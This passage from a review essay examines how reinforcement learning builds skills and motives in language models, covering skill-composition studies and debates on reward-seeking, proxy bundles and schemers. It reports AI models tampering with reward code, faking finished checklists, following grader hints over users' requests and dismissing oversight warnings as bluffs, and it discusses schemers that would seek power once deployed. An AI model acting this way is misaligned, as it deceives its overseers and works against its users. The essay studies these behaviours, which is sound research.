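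Villani, Daniels and colleagues later studied Nim in language models in *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics* (ICML 2026), describing the game in ordinary language and looking for shortcuts that the models learned during training. The exact strategy in their version depends on a remainder after division, and coarser versions of that remainder give rules that are only partly right. A model's performance could level off at one of these rules. By changing the order of the training material, the researchers could make a model learn a particular rule or avoid it.

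A simple version of Nim shows why a model might stop there. There is one heap, and players take one to five tokens per turn. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of six, so with 16 tokens in the heap, the right move is to take four. A model that had learned only whether the right number was odd or even, and guessed among the moves that fitted, would choose correctly 40 per cent of the time when a winning move existed, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among all five moves. Training reinforces the rule because it doubles the model's success, but it isn't clear that the model would go on to learn the full strategy.

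Useful intermediates helped Avida's programs reach complex functions, but the Nim result shows that learning can also stall at an intermediate. A model that had learned rough rules about what graders like, such as that they prefer long answers, might go on to work out what each grader checks. It might instead keep using the rough rules, especially if they already earned most of the available reward.

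### Amplifying what the base model can do

Language models already have many skills from pretraining when reinforcement learning begins, so researchers have argued about whether reinforcement learning teaches them anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct, a measure called pass@k. A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

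The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses could explain this result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. The base model solved 25 such questions from a set of school mathematics problems, and it gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The researchers concluded that training made good reasoning paths more frequent without adding new ones, and that the model lost some rare paths.

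Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked why the same training helps some models much more than others. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30.

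Before training, Qwen checked its results, abandoned approaches that weren't working, set itself smaller goals and worked backwards from the target much more often than Llama did. After the team briefly trained Llama on examples that showed these habits, reinforcement learning brought it to Qwen's level. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the habits. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent.

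When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but reduced setting smaller goals and working backwards. Each of those last two persisted when the model started with only that habit and backtracking. So a habit's survival depended partly on which others were available, much as the small benefit of eating citrate did little for bacteria while they could make larger gains on glucose.

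The results come close to supporting the "must exist first" objection, and Gandhi and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviours that appear in successful attempts. But they also show that the missing behaviours are easy to supply by other means, either with a small set of examples or with further pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for those behaviours.

Most of these studies measure skills, but one study of values also found that the starting model had a strong influence. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models situations such as having to give an opinion on someone's bad cake. From the answers, they estimated how heavily each model weighed being informative against being kind. They then followed eight training runs, which combined two base models, two sets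 of human or synthetic feedback and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The choice of base model and its pretraining data seemed to matter more for the final balance than the feedback or the training method. These estimates summarise multiple-choice answers, so they aren't direct evidence of what a model is trying to do.

### Combining functions that a model already knows

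Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether reinforcement learning can build new skills from old ones, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so that a model couldn't have seen them in pretraining or guessed what they did. One function removes repeated letters, and another copies the string a given number of times. Applying the first and then the second, with three copies, turns "book" into "bokbokbok".

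The team first taught an 8-billion-weight Llama model what each function did. Then they hid the definitions and trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Some models practised on single functions, some on chains of two, and some on a mixture. The team tested them on functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

| Practice during reinforcement learning | Single functions | Chains of two | Chains of three | Chains of four |
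| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single functions only | about 90% | below 25% | near 0 | near 0 |
| Including chains of two | not compared here | 64% | about 30% | about 15% |

The top row tests the independence assumption from the opening example. If a model applies one function correctly 90 per cent of the time, and chaining takes no other skill, it should solve 81 per cent of chains of two and 73 per cent of chains of three. The model solved far fewer. On chains of three, more than half of its failures came from ignoring the chain altogether, for example by applying only one function. So applying functions in sequence was a separate skill, which the model didn't learn by practising single functions.

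Practice on chains of two functions did teach the skill. The models then solved about 30 per cent of chains of three, up from 5 per cent, and about 15 per cent of chains of four, up from 1 per cent, although they had practised neither. They no longer ignored the chain, and most of their remaining mistakes were errors in a single function. The skill also carried over to Countdown. A model that knew basic Countdown moves but had never received reinforcement learning on the game went from 17 to 35 per cent on puzzles with three numbers. A model without those basic moves failed completely.

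Imitation worked much less well. After the team fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers to the same chains of two, its accuracy reached only 15 per cent on chains of two and never exceeded 2.6 per cent on chains of three. This may be partly because reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely.

Yuan and colleagues also used their chains to respond to Yue and colleagues. On single functions and chains of two, extra attempts let the original model catch up, as Yue's team had found. On chains of five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with about a thousand attempts. Yuan's team suggests that the earlier benchmarks contained problems the base models could already solve, so training on them encouraged little new learning. This seems a fair explanation, because training that rewards only correct answers changes a model little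 if it already gets them.

In several later experiments, practising combinations also helped more than practising parts. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, had models carry out operations on data structures such as lists and search trees. Models that practised single insertions and deletions hardly improved at long sequences of them, while models that practised sequences also did well on single operations. Part of the difficulty is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. In the hardest tasks, where a model had to work on separate branches and then merge the results, models that practised the parts still scored near zero on large problems, even though they were almost perfect on each part.

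*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar benefit in ordinary mathematics from practice on pairs of problems, joined so that the answer to one was an input to the other. A 4-billion-weight model that had practised on these pairs solved 69 per cent of problems made from three parts, against 40 per cent for one that had practised only on the original problems. For a 30-billion-weight model, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent.

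The finding also holds outside reinforcement learning. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) describes small networks that learned chains of up to five functions from worked examples. Networks trained on just 30 to 100 chains handled 3,125 unseen ones almost perfectly, but networks trained only on single functions couldn't combine them.

### Which combinations a model can reach

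Other studies with similar designs found that reinforcement learning couldn't start the process. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model to do arithmetic in a made-up number system. The model could be taught to reason forwards from the starting number or backwards from the result, and each method suited a different type of problem. A model that had learned both, and at first chose between them at random, reached at least 95 per cent accuracy after reinforcement learning, with most of the gain coming from matching the method to the problem. Models that knew only one method levelled off at about 60 per cent (forwards) or 50 per cent (backwards), and none of them invented the other method.

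Krishnamurthy and colleagues then built longer problems by feeding one answer into the next. Reinforcement learning on these problems achieved nothing if the model had learned only the separate skills, but if it had seen examples with two parts, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five. The team notes that this is in tension with Yuan's results.

The difference may come from which problems the models first trained on. Yuan's models trained on chains of two, which the starting model could already solve given enough attempts, so there were successes to reinforce. Krishnamurthy's models started with problems that had three or more parts. As in the opening example, how strongly training reinforces a combination depends on how often the model already produces it.

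*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. On chains of four functions, models trained directly with reinforcement learning stayed below 3 per cent. Models that first trained on worked examples of combining functions reached 40 to 48 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised them to between 50 and 61 per cent. The models without this warm-up did worse despite having twice as much training text.

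Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, asked models to write short programs from 119 basic operations on coloured grids. The base model solved no two-step problems, and a model trained on single steps still produced no two-step programs after reinforcement learning. When the training examples included 250 two-step programs, models solved 33.6 per cent of new two-step problems within 64 attempts.

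The examples had to require two steps. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can replace the two operations with one. Models learned almost nothing about combining steps from examples with such shortcuts. In a set of 100 examples, the success rate fell from 14.7 to 3.6 per cent as the share of examples that allowed a shortcut rose from 16 to 77 per cent. If this also holds for habits, a model would be unlikely to learn to combine checking the grader with shaping its answer on tasks where solving the problem earns the same score.

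The extent of these limits is uncertain. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often exceeded 69 per cent on mathematical skills they had practised separately but rarely combined them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found better transfer in programming, where a model could join two working pieces of code without a new idea, but performance stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution. Krishnamurthy and colleagues mention other work in which long reinforcement learning on hard problems seems to have produced new abilities, and they say that how this happens is perhaps the most important open question.

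The strongest evidence that neural networks build complex skills in steps comes from *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (ICML 2026), in which researchers knew everything the model had seen. They pretrained a network on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. They could check every step the network wrote. The network first became more reliable at the simple rewrites. It then discovered valid ways to do several rewrites in one step, reused them, and came to use them consistently. After this training, the network solved problems that the pretrained network rarely solved even with far more attempts.

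But the combined strategies appeared only when pretraining had organised the simple rules into procedures that reinforcement learning could compress; exposure to the rules alone wasn't enough.

The order in which models learn to combine skills also depends on the structure of the combination. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the shapes of the expressions models wrote in Countdown. Models mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d), which split the operations evenly, before deeply nested ones such as a − b ÷ (c + d). Expressions with most of the operations on the right remained fragile. So even when a model can do all four arithmetic operations, some ways of combining them are easier to learn than others.

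### Two networks that draw the same picture

These experiments measure whether a network can do something, not how the skill is organised inside it. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared the internal organisation of networks that did the same job but had different histories. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next batch. A small network drew each picture by calculating a colour for every point. One lineage ended in a picture of a skull, although nobody had set out to breed one.

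The team then used gradient descent to train networks with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The output was nearly identical, but the networks worked differently. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or close an eye, so it seemed to have separate parts for separate features. In the trained networks, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made little sense as changes to a skull. The researchers call the trained networks' organisation fractured and entangled, and suspect that large models may have it too.

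The Picbreeder network arose through random mutation and passed through many intermediate pictures that someone had found interesting, while the other network was trained by gradient descent toward one fixed picture. The Picbreeder network's tidier structure may therefore come from the intermediate pictures rather than from mutation, in which case gradient descent over a varied series of tasks might produce something similar. The trained network also had to reproduce only one picture, so its training did not reward reusable parts. Language models learn from an enormous variety of text, which does reward reuse, so it is uncertain how much of the contrast would appear in them.

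## Would training favour one general motive or a bundle of proxies?

Networks can combine simple skills into complex ones when training rewards the combination. A reward-seeking motive that arose this way would still share the network with other motives that earn reward. The arguments about whether it would displace them are mostly theoretical, but human evolution is a rough check, because human drives never merged into one. If an argument that AI motives would merge also implies that human drives should have merged, then either the argument is wrong or AI training differs from evolution in some relevant way.

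### Motives that earn the same score

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research compare motives on the principle that training strengthens a motive to the extent that the motive leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. They define a motive as a pattern in the network that makes an action more likely when it expects the action to lead to a certain result. The result can be as narrow as a closing bracket after every opening one.

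They draw a diagram of causes and effects for an imaginary coding model. The model's actions determine how many tests its code passes and how a second AI model rates the code, and these two results add up to the reward. The reward determines how much training strengthens the patterns that produced the actions, and therefore how much influence those patterns have in deployment, when people are using the model. To judge whether training would favour a motive, one finds its aim on the diagram and asks whether pursuing that aim would lead to influence in deployment.

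Sometimes the answer depends on what the model can do. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can edit the file, it will, but training doesn't use the file, so the edit doesn't reinforce the motive. If the only way to raise the number is to pass the tests, training reinforces the motive as much as it would a desire to pass them.

A model's score isn't enough to tell which motive it has. In a made-up example, a model attempts 100 tasks and can earn up to two points on each, one from the tests and one from the rating model. Ten tasks have a faulty test that only a wrong answer passes. The rating model gives 0.8 to plain code and 1 to code with long comments.

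| What the model wants | Points from tests | Points from ratings | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To write correct code | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| To write correct code, to satisfy any faulty test it notices, and to add long comments | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| To get reward | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| To gain power years later, which requires doing well in training first | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The developer presumably wanted the first motive, which earns the least. Mallen and Shlegeris call the bundle of proxies in the second row an "optimal kludge" and the model in the last row a schemer. These three models behave identically during training but may act very differently in deployment, where the schemer, for example, will look for opportunities to gain power. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) also concludes that the reward signal falls far short of determining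 a model's motives, and describes this as both a danger and a chance for developers to shape them.

Even a single general motive could take several forms. Mallen and Shlegeris use "fitness-seekers" for models that want influence in deployment or something that closely causes it, such as reward. The term does not refer to genes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes one kind that wants reward for the whole task, another that cares only about the credit its current action will receive, and a third that wants to be the version developers deploy. The first two behave alike when a task is scored once, at the end. The third behaves differently in what Redwood calls an honest test, where developers truthfully offer high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, but a model that wants to be deployed refuses because accepting would reveal a motive that developers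 would try to remove.

Developers test models before releasing them, so reward alone doesn't determine which motives survive. A pure reward-seeker would fail honest tests and no longer do best overall. The same tests could expose a bundle of proxies, but would be less likely to catch a competent schemer.

### New tasks and general motives

Mallen and Shlegeris's main reason to expect something more unified than a bundle of proxies is that proxies don't exist until training has built them. A model facing an unfamiliar kind of task has no habit suited to it, but it may know what would earn reward. If it acts on that knowledge and scores well, training strengthens the general motive. They compare this to pretraining, in which each text teaches a model both that text's particular words and general patterns. The patterns help with many other texts, so training strengthens them more overall.

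Suppose a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task. In each, a habit specific to that kind of task receives ten units of strengthening and the wish for reward receives one. At the end, each habit has ten units and the wish for reward has 1,000.

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the boundary between runs in which reward-seeking comes to dominate and runs in which it doesn't is roughly a straight line when diversity and starting probability are plotted on logarithmic scales. So each time the starting probability falls by a factor of ten, diversity has to rise by a roughly constant factor. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that diversity can make up for a low starting probability only if strengthening the motive on one kind of task also strengthens it on others. If the wish for reward in the example is actually 1,000 separate habits of thinking about 1,000 graders, each habit has only one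 unit.

The same comment adds that some motives may improve faster than others. A model that thinks explicitly about reward might be more likely to discover effective strategies, even if it is bad at this at first. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) similarly predicts that such models would adapt to a new grader after very little training, since they mainly need to learn what it rewards, while a model with fixed habits would have to change them.

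Human ancestors also met many unfamiliar conditions as they spread from Africa to places as different as the Arctic and the Australian desert, yet their drives didn't merge. This doesn't refute the argument, which assumes that the learner knows what would raise its fitness, because foragers knew little about that. Their existing drives also kept working, since people in the Arctic still needed food, warmth and children. AI training may differ in both respects, because a language model has learned about graders from text and a new grader can immediately make an old habit useless.

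### Fewer weights for one goal

A single goal that applies everywhere may need fewer weights than a long list of proxies. Training often favours solutions that use less of the network's capacity, so it could favour the single goal when both score equally well.

Comparisons of one general motive with a bundle of proxies usually count only the goals and leave out what the network needs to act on them. A model that wants reward still has to know what each grader checks. Suppose there are 50 graders, and that each proxy, each piece of knowledge about a grader, and the wish for reward takes one unit of the network. The bundle then takes 50 units and the reward-seeker 51. If the network would contain the knowledge about graders anyway, the wish for reward adds one unit and the proxies add 50. The saving from a single motive therefore depends on what the network has already learned for other reasons.

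Simplicity doesn't favour reward over every other general goal, either. A long-term goal such as gaining power is also simple, and there are many more possible long-term goals than versions of reward-seeking. But a schemer, which pursues reward only as long as this serves such a goal, needs extra reasoning to apply that condition. The condition never comes into play during training, so it might fade and leave a model that pursues reward for its own sake.

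The simplicity argument is more plausible for language models than for animals. Humans have separate drives concerning sugar, sex, snakes and babies, although "have many descendants" sounds like a much shorter instruction. But a genome can't simply refer to descendants, because it only guides the growth of a brain that learns the concept years later. A pretrained language model already has the concept of a grader, so fewer changes might be enough to make it a goal. The argument still gives no estimate of how large this advantage would be.

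### Updates towards a single goal

A "wrapper-mind" is an agent that uses all its problem-solving ability to pursue one fixed goal. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued against treating such agents as the standard picture of advanced AI. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* answers such objections with an argument about small updates. It accepts that shallow habits are often faster and good enough. A calculator, for example, needs no goals to do arithmetic.

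The essay argues that in a sufficiently varied set of environments, every proxy will somewhere diverge from what training rewards, which it calls R. Training corrects each resulting failure, and only an agent that explicitly pursues R needs no more corrections. Some environments also give the agent so few resources that it does well only by spending all of them on R. Any other goal then reduces its reward, so training gradually removes that goal. The essay expects training to move agents toward pursuing only R, though not necessarily all the way, and suggests that humans may have stopped halfway.

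In the comments below the essay, a critic objected that many agents need no corrections. An agent might want something else and pursue R only while training lasts. It might also stop trying new things, so training has nothing to correct. More varied tasks would tell an agent more about R, but this could change its beliefs without changing its goals. The critic also thought the claim risked becoming true by definition, because its defenders could explain away any agent that didn't pursue R by saying its training hadn't been varied enough.

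The critic's examples show how an agent's own behaviour limits what training can teach it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a boat learned early on to collect points by circling in a lagoon, which kept it from finishing the race and learning that finishing was worthwhile. In a second, hypothetical example, trainers start rewarding a strong chess program for sending its king unprotected towards enemy pawns. The program has already learned to protect its king, so it never makes such a move and never receives the reward.

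The essay's defender replied with a different version of the boat game, in which only winning the race earns reward and the boat has picked up a habit of making loops on the way. Shorter loops save time and win more often, so training shortens them until they disappear. The critic agreed that this would happen eventually but doubted that real training continues long enough. Both seem right. Training removes habits that lower reward when the agent's behaviour varies enough to show that they do, but it can't remove a habit that prevents the agent from ever trying the alternative.

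The defender also explained that R meant the natural goal that the rewards point to, such as winning the race, rather than the reward signal itself. So even if the argument succeeds, it predicts a model that wants to complete its tasks, provided that the graders are sound. If the graders have many different flaws, completing the task no longer explains all the rewards, and "whatever this grader will accept" explains them better. If the flaws are similar, this may not happen, because one extra proxy can cover them all.

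The wrapper-mind argument does worse than the others when applied to humans. The defender pointed out that our species spent most of its history as foragers under natural selection, which gave it plenty of time, and that food was often scarce. Yet people still have many goals that compete with having descendants. The critic's explanation was that small genetic changes probably couldn't produce a mutation that would aim all of a person's planning at fitness. If so, language models again differ from humans because they already understand what their training favours. But without that explanation, calling humans "halfway" saves the argument only by making it compatible with almost any number of drives. The argument would need an estimate of how quickly drives should merge.

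### Speed and the number of graders

Acting from habit is faster than working out what a grader wants. Mallen and Shlegeris add that it is also more reliable, since the model doesn't need to understand its situation correctly. A reward-seeker that wrongly guesses what a test checks may lose points on a task that a good programmer would have completed. By the same reasoning, reward-seekers have a slight advantage over schemers, which must also work out why reward is useful to them.

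Training may also use too few kinds of reward to make a general motive worthwhile. Developers might use only a single rating model, some tests and an answer checker, and a model could then earn the maximum reward with one motive for each. This weakens the argument from new tasks, because a thousand different mathematics problems with the same answer checker require only a wish to get the right answer. The variety that favours reward-seeking is in what graders reward, particularly where they reward something other than good work.

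Both points fit the human case. A forager who met a snake had no time to estimate how each response would affect the number of surviving grandchildren. The main things fitness depended on, such as food, safety, mates and children, also stayed the same for thousands of generations, so a limited set of drives could cover them. But people also plan slowly, and the need for speed alone can't explain why those plans don't aim at leaving more descendants.

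### What the model learned first

Two motives that earn the same reward needn't end up equally common. Suppose one motive guides a model in 10 per cent of its attempts and another in 1 per cent, and both always earn a reward of 1. The other 89 per cent earn nothing. Under the softmax formula, the first motive gets a larger push, so its lead grows. With exact updates in very small steps, the first motive is about 250 times as common as the second by the time 99 per cent of attempts earn the full reward.

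Mallen and Shlegeris roughly compare their framework to Bayesian inference, in which evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well leaves their relative odds unchanged. In this example, the odds go from 10 to 1 to about 250 to 1, although both motives fit the reward equally well. Mallen and Shlegeris call it somewhat plausible that each update depends so heavily on the motives already present that their diagram would not help much. The change in odds gives a reason to take that view seriously, though a real network with shared weights could behave differently. To illustrate the view, Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model that tries a way of cheating early in training, gets caught a few times and never tries it again, even though a subtler version would have earned more.

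The motives a model starts with may come from the characters it learned to imitate in pretraining. Anthropic's *persona selection model* (2026) describes later training mainly as refining one such character, the helpful assistant. If that is right, the assistant's ordinary motives would have an early advantage over new ones. Anthropic is less sure whether training also gives models goals of their own, and whether the account will hold as later training becomes longer and more intensive.

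The argument about early learning holds for humans, because their drives were in place long before anyone could have wanted descendants as such. A language model doesn't acquire its motives in that order. Before reinforcement learning begins, it can already imitate both a conscientious programmer and someone who studies the marking scheme, so whichever it imitates more often on its training tasks has the head start.

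### Reward as a thing to want

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued that reward would be a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and doesn't appear in the text or images a model uses to make decisions. Its meaning also depends on the training algorithm and becomes unclear outside training. Ngo compared this to people, who find it easier to care about their children than about their genes. On this view, a model might eventually come to want reward, but only after it had learned other goals. Another participant in the discussion added that reward usually arrives after a decision. Training would therefore tend to attach motives to things the agent can see when it chooses, such as "my opponent is in check".

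Paul Christiano replied that the comparison with genes was poor, because human ancestors didn't know about genes, while an AI model would obviously understand reward during training. He suggested comparing the wish to have children with the wish to leave a legacy after death. Many people want a legacy even though nobody observes their own. Reward also has a fairly clear ordinary meaning, which is the score an answer would get if developers used it for training. Christiano expected training to include many cases in which the answer that does the task well is not the one that convinces the grader, so a model that cared only about the task would get less reward.

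The disagreement was narrower than it sounds. Christiano thought there was a roughly even chance that a model would come to seek reward. Ajeya Cotra, whose essay on AI takeover had started the argument, gave a similar figure for a model caring about some version of reward. Ngo expected models to care about reward to some extent but thought other goals were more likely to make them dangerous.

Redwood Research weakens Ngo's objection by defining reward-seekers more broadly, to include models that want a high score from the rating model or want to perform well by whatever criteria training uses. Those are familiar ideas, like a student's interest in what will be on the exam. The concept still becomes strange in extreme cases, such as when a model gains full control of the process that rewards it. Redwood doubts that reward-seeking would stay central to a powerful AI that considered such cases.

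Human motives fit Ngo's argument, since people want visible things like food and babies. Christiano and another participant tried to estimate how strong this evidence is. Suppose reinforcement learners usually do come to care about reward. People might still care about the outside world, because evolution shaped human brains in other ways besides giving them reinforcement learning. If the chance of that is 80 per cent, then seeing that people care about the outside world favours the opposite hypothesis by a factor of at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, which would move someone from even odds to at most 56 per cent. The other participant put the chance at 20 per cent, which gives a factor of up to 5 and would move the same person to at most 83 per cent. They disagreed mainly about whether evolution had specially selected people to care about the world and not just about their own feelings of reward. This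 is hard to test, and Christiano's caution seems reasonable when the argument is about language models, which are so different from brains.

### Habits with an occasional override

A model could have both a general motive and a bundle of habits, though the arguments so far mostly treat them as alternatives. Mallen and Shlegeris credit Vivek Hebbar with the point that a model with a distant goal can also rely on habits that training has built for particular situations, as long as it knows when to override them. A driver on a familiar route doesn't think about the destination at every turn, but takes another road when the usual one is closed. Redwood Research similarly says that a reward-seeking model needn't reason about reward before every action, because it can reuse most of that reasoning.

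In a model of this kind, the speed of habits is no longer a reason to expect a pure bundle, but the override has to be worth its cost. Let p be the share of tasks on which overriding a habit helps, g the reward it gains there, and c the average cost per task of watching for such cases. Training strengthens the override if

p × g > c.

Suppose that a general motive gains one point by overriding the proxies on 5 per cent of tasks, and that watching for these cases loses 0.01 points per task, perhaps because developers penalise long answers. The net gain is 0.04 points per task. If only one task in 200 has a grading flaw to exploit, overriding gains 0.005 points per task and watching still loses 0.01, so training weakens the override. Better graders would therefore reduce the pressure towards a general motive even if they still had some flaws.

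A general motive could also share control with other motives. Redwood expects real fitness-seekers to have mixed motives, and describes two kinds of model that might result. One kind always acts as if it were in training, however strong the evidence against this. The other gives reward less weight the more confident it is that it isn't being trained. If it were 90 per cent sure that its answer wouldn't be used for training, reward would have a tenth of its usual weight, and other motives, good or bad, would mostly decide what it did. Training slightly favours the first kind, because the second will sometimes wrongly conclude that training is over and make less effort. This pressure may be weak if the model is rarely confident during training that it has been deployed.

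People come close to Hebbar's picture. They do most things by habit and override a habit when they notice a good reason, as a dieter does by refusing cake. But the dieter refuses it for health or appearance, not to have more descendants. Evolution built the ability to override habits without making it serve fitness. Reinforcement learning could train the same ability to aim more directly at a high score, since it strengthens an override soon after the override raises the score. It is unclear whether this produces a lasting desire for reward or only a skill that other motives can use, and the same problem made the wrapper-mind debate hard to settle.

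### Reflection and the limits of the description

Mallen has since written that the original framework left out what happens when an AI thinks about its own motives, which might matter more than training. Much of human motivation also comes from culture rather than from selection on ancestral behaviour. AI motives could change in a similar way if many copies of a model share memories and influence one another. A wish for reward on the current task may be especially unstable, because it gives the model little reason to preserve that wish, while even a weak long-term goal gives the model a reason to preserve that goal.

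Motives are also hard to count. Mallen and Shlegeris define a motive so broadly that any behaviour fits some collection of motives, each of which applies in only one situation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Researchers therefore should not assume they can simply inspect a network to find out whether it has one motive or many. But the two descriptions lead to different predictions when a grader starts to reward something new. A model with a general wish for reward should change its behaviour as soon as it learns of the new grader, while a model with a bundle of habits should change only after further training.

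According to *From personas to intentions*, most existing methods for studying a model's character describe how it behaves in familiar conditions or explore its behaviour without a fixed plan, so they provide little evidence to separate competing accounts of its motives. A more informative experiment would change what the model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same.

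## What has been measured in language models trained with reinforcement learning

Researchers have tried to change what models believe about their graders by putting a note in the prompt. They have also given models a chance to cheat. Some models then behaved like reward-seekers, but neither kind of test could establish why.

### Tampering and hints

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a graded series of tasks that it could exploit. Early tasks rewarded it for agreeing with a user's political views, and later ones for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave the model a task it had not trained on, in which it could access the code that calculated its reward. By Turner's count, it changed the code in 8 of 33,000 trials.

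The series of tasks resembles the reward table in Avida, where learning simpler functions led to a harder one, but here the milder exploits very rarely led to tampering. Training that included the last task would have had a few successes to reinforce, so the low rate doesn't show what further training would have done. The result fits the view in Turner's *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that most "reward hacking" consists of unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test answers into a program.

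*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which the user asks for an odd or an even number, but a field elsewhere in the prompt suggests that the other kind will earn the reward. The models tested were OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and two checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from reinforcement learning that aimed only at improving the model's abilities. In an example from OpenAI, a late checkpoint asked for an odd number noticed that the grader seemed to favour even ones, and returned 4.

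The late checkpoint followed such hints more often than the early one. It ignored them when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just picking whichever number stood out. It also followed a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, which it decoded by reasoning alone. It still followed hints when told that doing so would be misaligned, and when warned that humans would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. It sometimes dismissed that warning as a bluff.

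The drawback of putting a hint in the prompt is that the model may see it as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give an example of a model that sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. A model that cares about users would give the same answer.

### Teaching a model what its grader rewards

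Højmark and colleagues work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They ran the experiment mentioned at the start, which used invented documents about loops and list comprehensions to try to give a model a false belief that it would treat as ordinary knowledge.

An AI model wrote memos, news articles, style guides and academic papers that treated certain claims about graders as true, such as that OpenAI's graders reward list comprehensions. The team then trained the model under study to predict the text of about 4,600 documents for each claim, as in pretraining. The documents described what graders reward but not how AI models respond, because the model could otherwise have learned the response by imitation.

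The claims covered three choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should catch errors or stop when one occurs. The team chose them because none has a correct answer. The documents described the preferences of the graders, of people who use AI coding tools, and of OpenAI's leadership, as well as the requirements of a fictional EU law. The law served as a control because the team expected it to have the least influence on a model's code.

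### Why the beliefs have to conflict

A model that learns only that graders reward comprehensions may conclude that comprehensions are good style and that users want them too. It will then write more of them to help users, while a reward-seeker will write more of them to get the reward.

In early trials, the team deliberately trained each model to please one particular authority. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and switched to comprehensions. Behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the measurement couldn't identify which authority each model was trying to please.

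The team therefore taught each model two opposed preferences at once.

| What the model has learned | A model that serves users writes | A reward-seeker writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graders reward comprehensions | probably comprehensions | comprehensions |
| Graders reward comprehensions, users prefer loops | loops | comprehensions |
| Graders reward loops, users prefer comprehensions | comprehensions | loops |

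Two copies of the same model are needed, one for each of the last two rows, because a model may simply like comprehensions. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(graders want comprehensions, users want loops) − R(graders want loops, users want comprehensions).

A model that writes comprehensions 70 per cent of the time, whatever it believes the grader prefers, has a gap of zero. A model whose rate rises from 20 to 90 per cent when the grader's preference changes has a gap of 70 points. A negative gap means that the model follows users' preferences over the grader's.

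A model that already uses double quotation marks 95 per cent of the time can increase that rate by only 5 percentage points, however strongly the grader influences it. The team therefore compared odds (the chance of doing something divided by the chance of not doing it) on a logarithmic scale when averaging over several styles.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on the models with a known target, which they had built from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On short Python tasks, each model sided with the authority it had learned to please. For the grader-pleasing model, the gap between graders and users was 81 points. But the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. That is plausible, and if so, the change in the gap between two versions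 of a model is easier to interpret than the size of a single gap.

### The trend during o3's training

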